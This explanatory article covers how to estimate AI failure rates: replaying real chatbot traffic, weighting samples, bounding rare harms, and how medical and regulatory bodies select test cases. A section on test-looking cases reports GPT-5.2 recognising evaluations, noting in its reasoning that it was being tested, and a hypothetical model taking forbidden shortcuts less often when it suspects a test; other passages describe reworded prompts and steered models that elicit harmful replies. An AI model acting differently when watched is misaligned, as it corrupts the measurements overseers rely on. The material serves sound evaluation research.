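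Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before looking at the outcomes. The March forecasts did not beat estimates from challenging prompts by a statistically significant margin (p = 0.13). The April forecasts initially did (p = 0.006), but the evidence was much weaker (p = 0.047) after the team corrected a mistake that had handicapped the challenging prompts. So there is reasonable evidence that replaying ordinary traffic works better than using challenging prompts, but the evidence from forecasts made before a release is weak.

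### Error from the environment and from the case mix

A replay can go wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model or because the simulated product differs from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running GPT-5.4 in the simulated environment on real conversations that users had with it after release. This run had the correct case mix, so any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates came from the environment. To measure the effect of the case mix, they compared this run with GPT-5.4's replies to older GPT-5.2 conversations in the same environment.

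The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and has since fixed it. For two neighbouring releases, choosing the right conversations therefore mattered less than reproducing the conditions under which the model answers them.

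Reproducing those conditions is harder for agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second language model to simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A third model compared real and simulated sessions side by side and tried to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator lacked the extra material, the figure was only 11.6%. The sample included only tasks from staff traffic for which OpenAI had a complete copy of the code.

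The mix of cases also changes over time. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 used conversations from 11 December to 31 January, a period that includes the winter holidays, to predict behaviour between 12 and 26 March. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for earlier models and found that the rate for a typical category varied more while one model was in use than it changed from that model to the next. Only the largest differences were greater between models. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so users' behaviour may explain only part of the variation. Still, a developer who compares one week before a release with one week after it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the new model. Williams and colleagues now think that using the most recent conversations would have reduced their errors.

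### Cases that look like tests

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 on established tests, including coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios designed to elicit deception or cheating. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then read each session and classified it as real use or a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the established test sessions as tests, depending on the type of test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Many of the real conversations it labelled as tests were homework or users trying out the model.

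Obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and instructions to save the answer in a file called solution.py, seem to have driven these judgements. The clues come from the way people write tests, so a hard case taken from real traffic need not contain them. OpenAI says many of its test sets consist of real conversations and don't have this problem. Its challenging prompts were not part of the comparison.

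Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In the tests of deception, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its private reasoning that it was being evaluated in 26.8% of sessions, compared with 0.018% in real use. This rate depends heavily on the mix of tests. About 60% of the sessions came from one of the 15 tests, in which the model is asked to sabotage a safety evaluation, and it mentioned being evaluated in 44% of those sessions. The rate across the other 14 tests combined was about 2%, which is still roughly 100 times the rate in real use.

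If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the measured error rate within each stratum, e(s), is distorted, and correct weights can't fix that. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of coding tasks when it believes the work is real, and in 2% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in three quarters of the test cases and never in real use, the measured rate is 4% and the true rate is 10%. The measured rate can also be too high, since a model might take more shortcuts when it thinks a task is artificial and nobody would be harmed.

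There is some evidence that thoughts about oversight or grading affect a model's decisions. Williams and colleagues had a language model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 100, how far such thoughts had influenced what it did. The average was 51 in tests of deception and 73 in tests of cheating on tasks, but 0.08 in real use. These ratings are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. A stronger experiment would be to remove the clues that prompt these thoughts from a test, leave the task unchanged and see whether the model behaves differently.

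### Which traffic the sample leaves out

A random draw from ChatGPT's logs sounds representative, but it represents only the conversations on the list. Williams and colleagues left out:

- users who don't allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models
- Temporary Chats
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations
- the API, through which other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products
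- conversations with file attachments
- OpenAI's own staff and its coding tool Codex, except in the separate experiment on coding

According to the paper, its rates best describe this filtered traffic. The exclusions matter for safety because they probably aren't random. They remove conversations in which someone uploads a blood test result and asks what it means, or opens a Temporary Chat to ask about something embarrassing or illegal. If the included 60% of traffic had 50 violations per 100,000 replies and the other 40% had 150, the overall rate would be 90. Sampling more of the included conversations would make the estimate of 50 more precise but would not bring it closer to 90.

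The previous model also influences which conversations exist. If GPT-5.2 refuses a request and the user gives up, there is no next message for GPT-5.4 to answer. In a replayed conversation, the old model wrote all the earlier replies and the new model adds only one. A failure that builds up over 20 replies, such as encouraging someone to depend on the chatbot, could therefore look different in real use. In early experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several replies didn't meaningfully improve their estimates.

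Past traffic is least informative about new uses. A product that has just launched, as ChatGPT Health had in January 2026, has no conversations to replay. A model with a new capability will attract requests that nobody made before. Williams and colleagues found that the case mix changed little enough between GPT-5 releases to allow useful forecasts, but they warn that this isn't evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capabilities.

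### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside OpenAI can replay WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the results with the models' real misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT.

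On average, the WildChat estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT traffic. That is surprisingly good for conversations that were at least a year old and whose users knew that others would read them. An outside evaluator could use WildChat to tell a failure that happens once in 1,000 replies from one that happens once in 100,000. WildChat is much less useful for choosing between two similar models, since its estimates correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, and guessing would be right half the time.

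Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which makes some misbehaviour hard to detect, such as presenting as fact something that the reasoning shows to be invented. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for deception and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the increase could be due to chance.

All of these comparisons use OpenAI's models and ChatGPT traffic. WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may resemble ChatGPT traffic more closely than traffic to other companies' chatbots. An evaluator can run the same 100,000 conversations through any company's model, but needs that company's real misbehaviour rates to measure the estimates' error.

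## Weighting an unrepresentative set, and estimating rare failures

Random samples of real use, such as those used in deployment simulation, contain few examples of rare failures. Testers can find more by drawing extra cases from the traffic where they expect failures. The share of failures in that sample will be higher than in real use, but testers can correct for this if they know how much more likely some cases were to be sampled than others.

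### Weighting by the chance of selection

In *stratified sampling*, testers divide the traffic into strata, draw cases at random within each one, and combine the results using the shares from real use:

R̂ = Σ w(s) × ê(s)

The hats mark estimates. The number of cases per stratum doesn't appear in the formula, so testers can draw as many as they like from each. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that the estimate is right on average however testers divide their budget, provided every stratum gets at least one case.

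The *Horvitz-Thompson estimator* does the same thing case by case. Let yᵢ be 1 if case i is a failure and 0 if it isn't, let πᵢ be the chance that case i had of entering the sample, and let N be the number of cases in the traffic. Then

R̂ = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

A case that had a one in ten chance of inclusion gets a weight of 10, because it represents itself and about nine similar cases that the testers didn't draw. The Hájek estimator divides the weighted total of failures by the sum of the weights instead of by N, the number of cases in the full set. It is slightly biased in small samples but often varies less from one sample to the next. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares the Hájek estimator with other methods for estimating how often language models for code fail.

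In *post-stratification*, testers draw the sample first, then weight each stratum to match its share of the population. If 12% of the sampled questions are medical but the logs show that 10% of all questions are medical, each medical question gets a weight of 10/12 and each other question 90/88. The Begg and Greenes correction for partial verification works this way, with the test result as the stratum. Testers can also post-stratify a benchmark that is not a random sample, but they must assume that the system fails as often on the benchmark's medical questions as on users' medical questions.

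*Importance weights* extend the idea to cases generated by a simulator or model instead of taken from a list. If case x has probability P(x) in use and Q(x) in the test, its weight is P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is the average of y × P(x)/Q(x) over the test cases.

All these methods work only if every kind of case that occurs in deployment had some chance of being selected, because no weight can make up for a missing stratum. Testers can safely leave out cases on which the system never fails, but they seldom know in advance which ones those are.

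### A filter and 2,000 turns

Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of a chatbot's turns as risky. The chatbot fails on 2% of flagged turns and 0.01% of the rest. Its true failure rate is

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.01% ≈ 0.03%

The testers don't know these failure rates, and they can check 2,000 turns. A simple random sample of that size would contain 0.6 failures on average, and more than half of the time it would contain none. If the testers instead check 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged turns, they can expect 20 failures among the flagged turns and 0.1 among the unflagged ones.

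Of a million turns, 10,000 are flagged and 990,000 are not. A sample of 1,000 turns from each group contains 20 failures, all in flagged turns. Each sampled flagged turn had a one in ten chance of selection, so it gets a weight of 10, while each sampled unflagged turn gets a weight of 990. The 20 failures therefore count as 200 in a million, an estimated failure rate of 0.02%. Without weights, the rate would appear to be 1%.

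About nine times in ten, the unflagged half contains no failures and the estimate is around 0.02%, a third below the true rate. Otherwise it usually contains one failure, which counts as 990 and raises the estimate to about 0.12%, four times the true rate. These errors cancel out over many repetitions, but the testers run the test only once.

Finding no failures in the unflagged half of the sample rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%, in unflagged traffic. The overall rate could then be as high as 0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.3% ≈ 0.32%, which is more than ten times the true rate. Nearly all of that upper bound comes from the unflagged traffic.

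The table compares three ways to allocate the 2,000 checks. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true rate of 0.03%. For the two split samples, the last column assumes no failures among the unflagged turns and treats the 2% rate for flagged turns as exact. For the simple sample, it assumes no failures at all.

| | Expected failures | Standard error | Upper bound on the overall rate |
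|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 0.6 | 0.039% | 0.15% |
| 1,000 flagged, 1,000 unflagged | 20.1 | 0.032% | 0.32% |
| 250 flagged, 1,750 unflagged | 5.2 | 0.025% | 0.19% |

The equal split gives engineers by far the most failures to study, but it barely improves the estimate and gives the weakest upper bound. The third design is close to *Neyman allocation*, which minimises the standard error by making the number of cases in each stratum proportional to w(s) × √(e(s) × (1 − e(s))). To use it, testers need a rough idea of the failure rates they are trying to measure, perhaps from a small pilot.

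Unequal weights also waste part of the sample when testers use it to measure something unrelated to the filter, such as the share of turns in French. A common approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σ weights)² / Σ (weights²)

For the equal split, this gives about 1,020, so the 2,000 turns are roughly as informative as half as many random ones. Testers sometimes cap the largest weights to make an estimate less variable. In this example, a cap would make the estimate too low on average, because it would give too little weight to the failures that the filter missed.

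A targeted sample helps more when testers can better guess where the failures are. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, compared targeted and random sampling in simulations on six datasets where they knew every error. On images of handwritten digits, the system misread about 1%. There, combining strata with importance weights was nine times as efficient as random sampling, which would have needed about nine times as many labels for the same precision. On breast cancer data, importance weights alone did slightly worse than random sampling because the scores used to pick cases predicted the errors poorly. Adding strata made the method 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling.

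### The rule of three

The bound of 3 in 1,000 comes from the *rule of three*, a shortcut for the upper bound after a test without failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of no failures in n cases, equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Excluding a failure rate of one in ten million takes about 30 million cases without a failure. A system ten times safer, with one failure in 100 million cases, would still have a 26% chance of failing at least once in such a test. A grader that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 2,000 would also produce 15,000 false alarms for someone to check.

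Public test sets are far smaller. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 has a 73% chance of giving no harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The largest set in that review has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result would exclude only rates above 0.14%.

Drug safety researchers have used the rule of three since at least 1975. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and researchers can also apply it to subgroups. A trial of 3,000 patients with no liver failure rules out a rate above 0.1%. If only 150 patients were over 80, the trial rules out a rate above 2% for that age group. The same calculation applies to each stratum in a chatbot evaluation.

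Proof can replace some of the sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) considers programs for which mathematical reasoning can rule out failure on all but a share w of the inputs. Testers then need to sample only from that share, which reduces the number of cases required to w times the original number. Certifying a failure rate of one in a billion takes three billion runs without a failure by sampling alone, but 30 million if proofs cover 99% of the inputs. A filter that flags risky conversations can't provide this reduction, because nobody has proved that the conversations it leaves out are safe.

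The rule also assumes that testers know what counts as a failure. Statisticians can estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new kind of failure with the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of cases. If six kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 3,000 coding sessions, this chance is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid no matter when testers decide to stop.

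### Simulated lane changes

Americans drove about 99 million miles for every fatal crash in 2013, so measuring the crash rate of an automated car on public roads would take an enormous amount of driving. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) used importance sampling to estimate how often such a car would hit a vehicle that cuts in front of it.

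Researchers started with 403,581 lane changes recorded in ordinary traffic in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. They took those in which the gap was closing and fitted one curve to the size of the gap and another to the time left before a collision. They then skewed the curves so that simulated drivers cut in more dangerously, and tested a computer model of an automated car against these cut-ins. They weighted each crash by P(x)/Q(x), the probability of that cut-in in real traffic divided by its probability in the skewed simulation. If the simulation produces a certain cut-in 1,000 times as often as real drivers do, a crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash.

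The table shows how much driving each method needed to estimate a rate to within 20%, with 80% confidence. A conflict means the car came too close to the other vehicle.

| | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles in the skewed simulation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crashes | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injuries | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

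Importance sampling accounts for only part of these ratios. For conflicts, it reduced the number of simulated lane changes from 5,900 to 364, a factor of 16. The rest of the 2,770 ratio comes from skipping the miles of driving between lane changes.

Zhao and colleagues checked that the skewed simulation gave the same conflict rate as an unskewed one. This shows that the weights were right for the fitted curves, but not that the curves were right for real drivers, because both simulations used them. Most recorded lane changes were safe, so the shape of the dangerous end depends heavily on which type of curve the researchers chose. For the time to a collision, an exponential curve and a Pareto curve fitted almost equally well, and the researchers chose the exponential for simplicity.

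That choice could matter a lot, because Pareto curves fall off more slowly than exponential ones. Suppose a measure of danger has an average of 1. Under an exponential curve, it exceeds 10 in about one of every 22,000 lane changes. Under a Pareto curve with the same average and an illustrative shape parameter of 0.1, it exceeds 10 in about one of every 1,800. If real drivers followed the Pareto curve, a simulation based on the exponential one would greatly underestimate how often the most dangerous cut-ins happen, however many miles it ran.

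### Rare replies to a single prompt

Because a language model's replies vary from run to run, one safe reply to a prompt doesn't rule out a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models the 313 StrongREJECT requests. When set to always pick the most likely next word, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful reply.

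The second figure is very sensitive to grading errors. A grader that wrongly marked one safe reply in 10,000 as harmful would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. Another model, Olmo-3-7B, reached only 17.9%, so the grader's error rate can't have been that high for every model.

To avoid sampling so many replies, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less often. They sampled replies from the unsafe version and weighted each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This method matched the results of brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000.

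The method assumes that the unsafe version produces every important kind of harmful reply reasonably often. Suppose the original model gives dangerous instructions openly in one reply per million and hides them in a story in nine per million, for a total rate of ten per million. The unsafe version gives them openly in half its replies but hides them in a story in only one reply per ten million. A sample of 1,000 replies from the unsafe version will almost certainly contain no stories, so the estimate will be about one per million, a tenth of the true rate, and nothing in the data will suggest a problem. If a story does appear, it will have a weight of 90, and the estimate will jump to 9%.

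Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. Their method changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, to make the rare event more common, and limits this change when the importance weights become unstable. It was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling in tests of whether a reply would contain particular pieces of text, for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. But the estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of estimates for a typical event rarer than one in ten million fell within a factor of about 16 of the true value.

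Testers can also keep the original model and change how they allocate computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, pause the model partway through its replies, copy the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and drop some of the others. If they replace one partial reply with five copies, each copy gets a fifth of the original's weight. They prove that the estimate is right on average even if they misjudge which replies to copy, although it is then less precise.

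No estimation method is best for every purpose. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated how often very small models choose a particular next word across random inputs, at rates from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs leading to that word often found none and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when an underestimate would be much worse than a false alarm.

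### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Knowing the risk for one prompt isn't enough to estimate the risk across everything users type. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply rose from five in a trillion for the original wording to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording. A deployment with millions of prompts will include wordings riskier than any in the test.

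Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky those wordings will be. They measure each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance p that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten prompts with the highest scores and fit a straight line,

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. Extending the line gives the risk they expect from the worst of 10,000 or 100,000 prompts.

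Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁵. On the fitted line, the exponent shrinks in size by a sixth each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, from −6 to −5 to about −4.2 to about −3.5. The worst of 100,000 prompts would have about a one in 3,000 chance of producing the behaviour, even though testers had tried only 1,000.

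The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information.

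The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the riskiest test prompt and that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. The first assumption fails if a small group of prompts works differently. Suppose one prompt in 50,000 uses a trick that succeeds half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts has only a 2% chance of including one, so the fitted line would usually not reflect the trick. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include two on average. People who misuse a model also look for such tricks and share them, which breaks the second assumption. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts on different kinds of prompts, and their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many prompts as the test.

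Angell and colleagues used their more direct estimates of harm in a similar forecast. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to the test and predicted the worst cases among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but both parts contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on new wordings of familiar requests, but it did not test new kinds of request.

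### Two sets, reported separately

Many useful test cases have an unknown chance of selection. A radiologist who remembers a strange X-ray and adds it to a test set can't say how likely it was to be included, so the X-ray has no valid weight. Testers can still use such cases if they build two sets, a representative one to estimate the error rate and an enriched one to find failures, and report the results separately.

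Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues (2022), in *The Challenge Dataset*, did this at a group of community hospitals in Mississauga, Canada. They evaluated commercial software that marks chest X-rays as normal or abnormal, so that radiologists can read the abnormal ones first. Their representative set contained 250 X-rays. The enriched set contained 160 they picked because the software might fail on them: 40 with critical findings, 20 with unusual findings, 20 with a single finding, 40 of poor quality and 40 of collapsed lungs. They chose the collapsed-lung X-rays so that half the patients had a chest tube, the usual treatment, because software can learn to spot the tube instead of the collapse.

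The developer had reported a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 93%, but specificity on the representative set was 83%. The table shows the sensitivities with their 95% confidence intervals.

| | X-rays | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Representative set | 250 | 75% (67–82%) |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% (36–68%) |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% (27–73%) |
| Single findings | 20 | 50% (27–73%) |

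The 75% is the most useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to rely on the software, because it describes ordinary patients there. The enriched set shows where the software makes dangerous errors. One of the missed X-rays showed air in the middle of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency, and three other AI models missed it too. That case alone might justify changing how the hospital uses the software.

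Pooling the sets would have hidden both results. If about half of the 250 X-rays were abnormal, as the researchers expected, combining the critical, unusual and single findings would give a sensitivity of about 66%. That figure would not describe any group of patients, and adding another 20 unusual X-rays would change it.

The representative set also has weaknesses. Its X-rays were the 250 most recent ones, though Sanayei and colleagues call them random. At roughly 40,000 studies a year, they may cover only a few days. Part of the gap between 96% and 75% may also come from a change in what counted as abnormal, since the software looks for ten kinds of problem in the lungs and chest, while the hospital counted any abnormality.

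The enriched set covers only some of the ways the software could fail. Apart from 20 normal X-rays of poor quality, it contains only abnormal ones, so it can't show which harmless features cause false alarms. The researchers also found many of its cases by searching radiologists' reports for words such as "aneurysm" and "bullet", a search that would have missed any finding the radiologist had overlooked.

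Some of the enriched cases could also have helped to estimate the error rate if the testers had drawn them at random from a known pool. If a search of the year's reports finds 400 collapsed lungs and the testers draw 40 at random, each of the 400 has a one in ten chance of selection, so each case drawn gets a weight of 10. The testers can then combine those 40 with a random sample of all the other X-rays from that year. Cases that someone chose by hand would still have to stay in a separate set.

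## What standards and regulators require on case selection

What developers must do or report when selecting test cases depends on the field, and medicine has the most detailed rules. Most of these are disclosure rules, which let researchers choose cases however they like as long as they explain how. Representativeness rules go further and require test cases to resemble those the system encounters in use. Few rules of either kind apply to chatbots and other general-purpose systems.

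### How reviewers grade patient selection

Researchers who combine many diagnostic studies in one review usually grade each study for risk of bias. The most common tool is QUADAS-2, short for Quality Assessment of Diagnostic Accuracy Studies, which dates from 2011. The *QUADAS-2 Evaluation Form* has three questions on patient selection, paraphrased here:

- Did the researchers enrol consecutive patients or a random sample?
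- Did they avoid recruiting people with and without the disease separately?
- Did they avoid excluding patients inappropriately?

Three further questions on verification cover whether every patient received a reference standard, whether they all received the same one, and whether the analysis included everyone. A study of eye-screening software would do badly on the third if it excluded patients with unreadable photographs.

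Evidence supports the questions. Case-control studies tend to overestimate accuracy, and Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of 31 meta-analyses in which studies that did not enrol consecutive patients overestimated it by 50%. But a yes-or-no answer can't show how large the error is in a particular study. Biesheuvel and colleagues sampled patients with and without clots separately and corrected for it by weighting, but the second question, read literally, still counts against them. A study of consecutive patients at a specialist hospital passes all three questions, although its results may not apply in a family practice. QUADAS-2 has a separate rating for that problem, called *applicability*.

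A revised tool, QUADAS-3, came out in February 2026. According to the University of Bristol, reviewers now begin by defining the ideal accuracy trial for their question and grade individual accuracy estimates. Grading estimates individually suits studies like the Mayo Clinic experiment on aortic stenosis, where the figures for the extreme cohort and the full range of patients deserve different grades.

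### How many AI studies fall short

*Quality assessment standards in artificial intelligence diagnostic accuracy systematic reviews* (Jayakumar, Sounderajah and colleagues, 2022) collected the QUADAS-2 grades of 423 AI studies from reviews published up to 2020. Reviewers had rated 243 of them (57.5%) at high or unclear risk of bias in patient selection, the worst result for any part of the tool. "Unclear" usually means the paper left out the necessary information. Among 115 studies of AI that reads scans such as CT and MRI, 16 were at high risk and 54 were unclear, so poor reporting was more common than selection known to be at high risk of bias.

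More recent reviews give very different counts. *Artificial intelligence for detecting autism spectrum disorder* rated 23 of 26 studies at high risk, mainly because of convenience samples, case-control designs and narrow study populations. *Systematic scoping review of external validation studies of AI pathology models*, which covers lung cancer, rated 86% at high risk. These studies tested a model on outside data, which many readers would take as a sign of quality, but 82% of them described the participants too poorly for the reviewers to judge whether the results applied to the intended patients.

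In *Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, 18 of 29 studies were at high or unclear risk. In *Assessment of the Diagnostic Performance and Clinical Impact of AI*, a review of software for detecting fatty liver, 16 of 36 were at high risk. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also found that patient selection was the weakest area, with ten studies at high risk, partly because of enriched case-control samples.

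Two reviews were much more favourable. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis of Cervical Degenerative Diseases* found high risk in only 4 of 21 studies, all of which used case-control designs. *Cancer Risk Prediction Using Machine Learning for Supporting Early Cancer Diagnosis* found it in 5 of 34, mostly because those studies gave no clear rationale for their sample size or didn't specify their data source. Sample size has little to do with how researchers chose their patients, so part of the spread between reviews probably comes from how reviewers apply the tools.

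*AI Decision Support for Emergency Triage of Large Vessel Occlusion* reviews software that looks for blocked brain arteries in people with a suspected stroke. It grades the same ten studies with two tools. Under PROBAST+AI, which is for prediction models, nine studies had a low risk of bias and one was unclear. Under QUADAS-3, all ten had a high risk of bias in the selection of participants, so a company could truthfully cite either result.

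Reviewers also disagree about how much each flaw should count. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of AI that reads dental X-rays, added a question about whether researchers had sampled images consecutively or at random instead of picking good ones. A bad answer did not by itself earn a study a high-risk rating. An overlap between training and test patients did, because the reviewers reasoned that it biases the result directly. But picking readable images can matter a great deal too, as it did for IDx-DR at the German diabetes centre.

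### What authors must report

Reviewers can only grade what a paper reports. STARD-AI is a checklist of 40 items for studies of diagnostic AI, and EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, an entry in a register of such guidelines, gives its publication date as 15 September 2025. It extends an older checklist, STARD 2015, with 14 items specific to AI. In paraphrase, authors report the following about their cases:

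- the rules for including and excluding both patients and data, in the order applied
- where, when and on what basis they found eligible patients
- whether the patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series
- whether the data came from routine care, from collection for the study or from an open repository
- how they handled unclear results and missing data
- how severe the disease was, and what other conditions the patients without it had
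- whether the proportion of patients with the disease matches that in the intended population

The item on severity and other conditions lets readers look for a spectrum effect. The last item, on the intended population, is new in STARD-AI.

An author can comply with all of this and still have an unrepresentative test set. For example, the protocol for *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of software that detects AI-written text, goes through STARD-AI item by item. Under the item on type of series, it states that the human-written papers are among the most cited in their field, with equal numbers from each period. That clear description is all STARD-AI requires. Readers can tell from it that the study can't directly estimate how often the software would wrongly accuse the author of an ordinary paper.

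Other checklists work the same way. The *TRIPOD+AI Checklist*, for models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, has authors describe the target population and how representative their data are. REFINE, a checklist for studies of language models in medicine, has them report the model's version, release date and training cut-off. Readers can compare these dates with those of the cases to see whether the model could have trained on the cases.

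A checklist only helps if authors follow it, and none of the 34 studies in the review of cancer risk models stated that it had followed the TRIPOD guidelines.

### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on clinical tests of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images. It allows companies to enrich a test set with diseased cases but warns that enrichment can change how radiologists read the images. A radiologist who finds cancer in every second mammogram may search harder than one who rarely finds it, and weighting the diseased and healthy cases differently can't correct for that. The guidance is a recommendation, so a company may take another approach if it can justify it to the agency.

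Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system to be relevant and "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. The data must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use the system. High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage, as well as many medical devices. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently" or prescribe a sampling method. Developers must describe their test data in technical documentation for the authorities, but the public may never see it.

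These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the two dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Other articles of the Act cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them and document the results, but no article requires the test cases to represent what users ask.

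### Guidance for general-purpose AI

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, is the main US source of guidance on testing language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, NIST AI 800-2. Adoption is voluntary.

NIST AI 800-3, a companion report from February 2026, bears more directly on case selection. It distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, which is its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and running the test again adds no information. If the 200 questions are a random draw from a much larger pool, the model's accuracy on the whole pool has a 95% confidence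 interval of about 74% to 85%. A developer who reports 80% with no margin of error is describing the model's accuracy on those 200 questions only.

NIST estimates generalized accuracy with a *generalized linear mixed model*. A simple version uses the formula from item response theory and assumes that the questions' difficulties are random draws from a bell curve. Averaging the probability of a correct answer over the curve gives the generalized accuracy. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks and found it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

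The method can't make benchmark questions resemble the ones users ask. One of the three benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, consists of science questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Generalized accuracy on this benchmark applies to other questions that would pass the same filter. A company that wants to know how its chatbot handles ordinary science homework would need to test it on a sample of homework questions.

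Other official work leaves case selection largely to the evaluator. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that work on AI testing, published a best-practice document in July 2026 that excludes how to build an evaluation and how to interpret its results. It also excludes adversarial tests, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In August, NIST (2026) published a draft framework for designing assessments around a particular use.

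NIST is also running its own tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that hides the test data from developers beforehand and starts with models that handle both images and text. This guards against contamination, but a secret test set can still have an unusual mix of cases.

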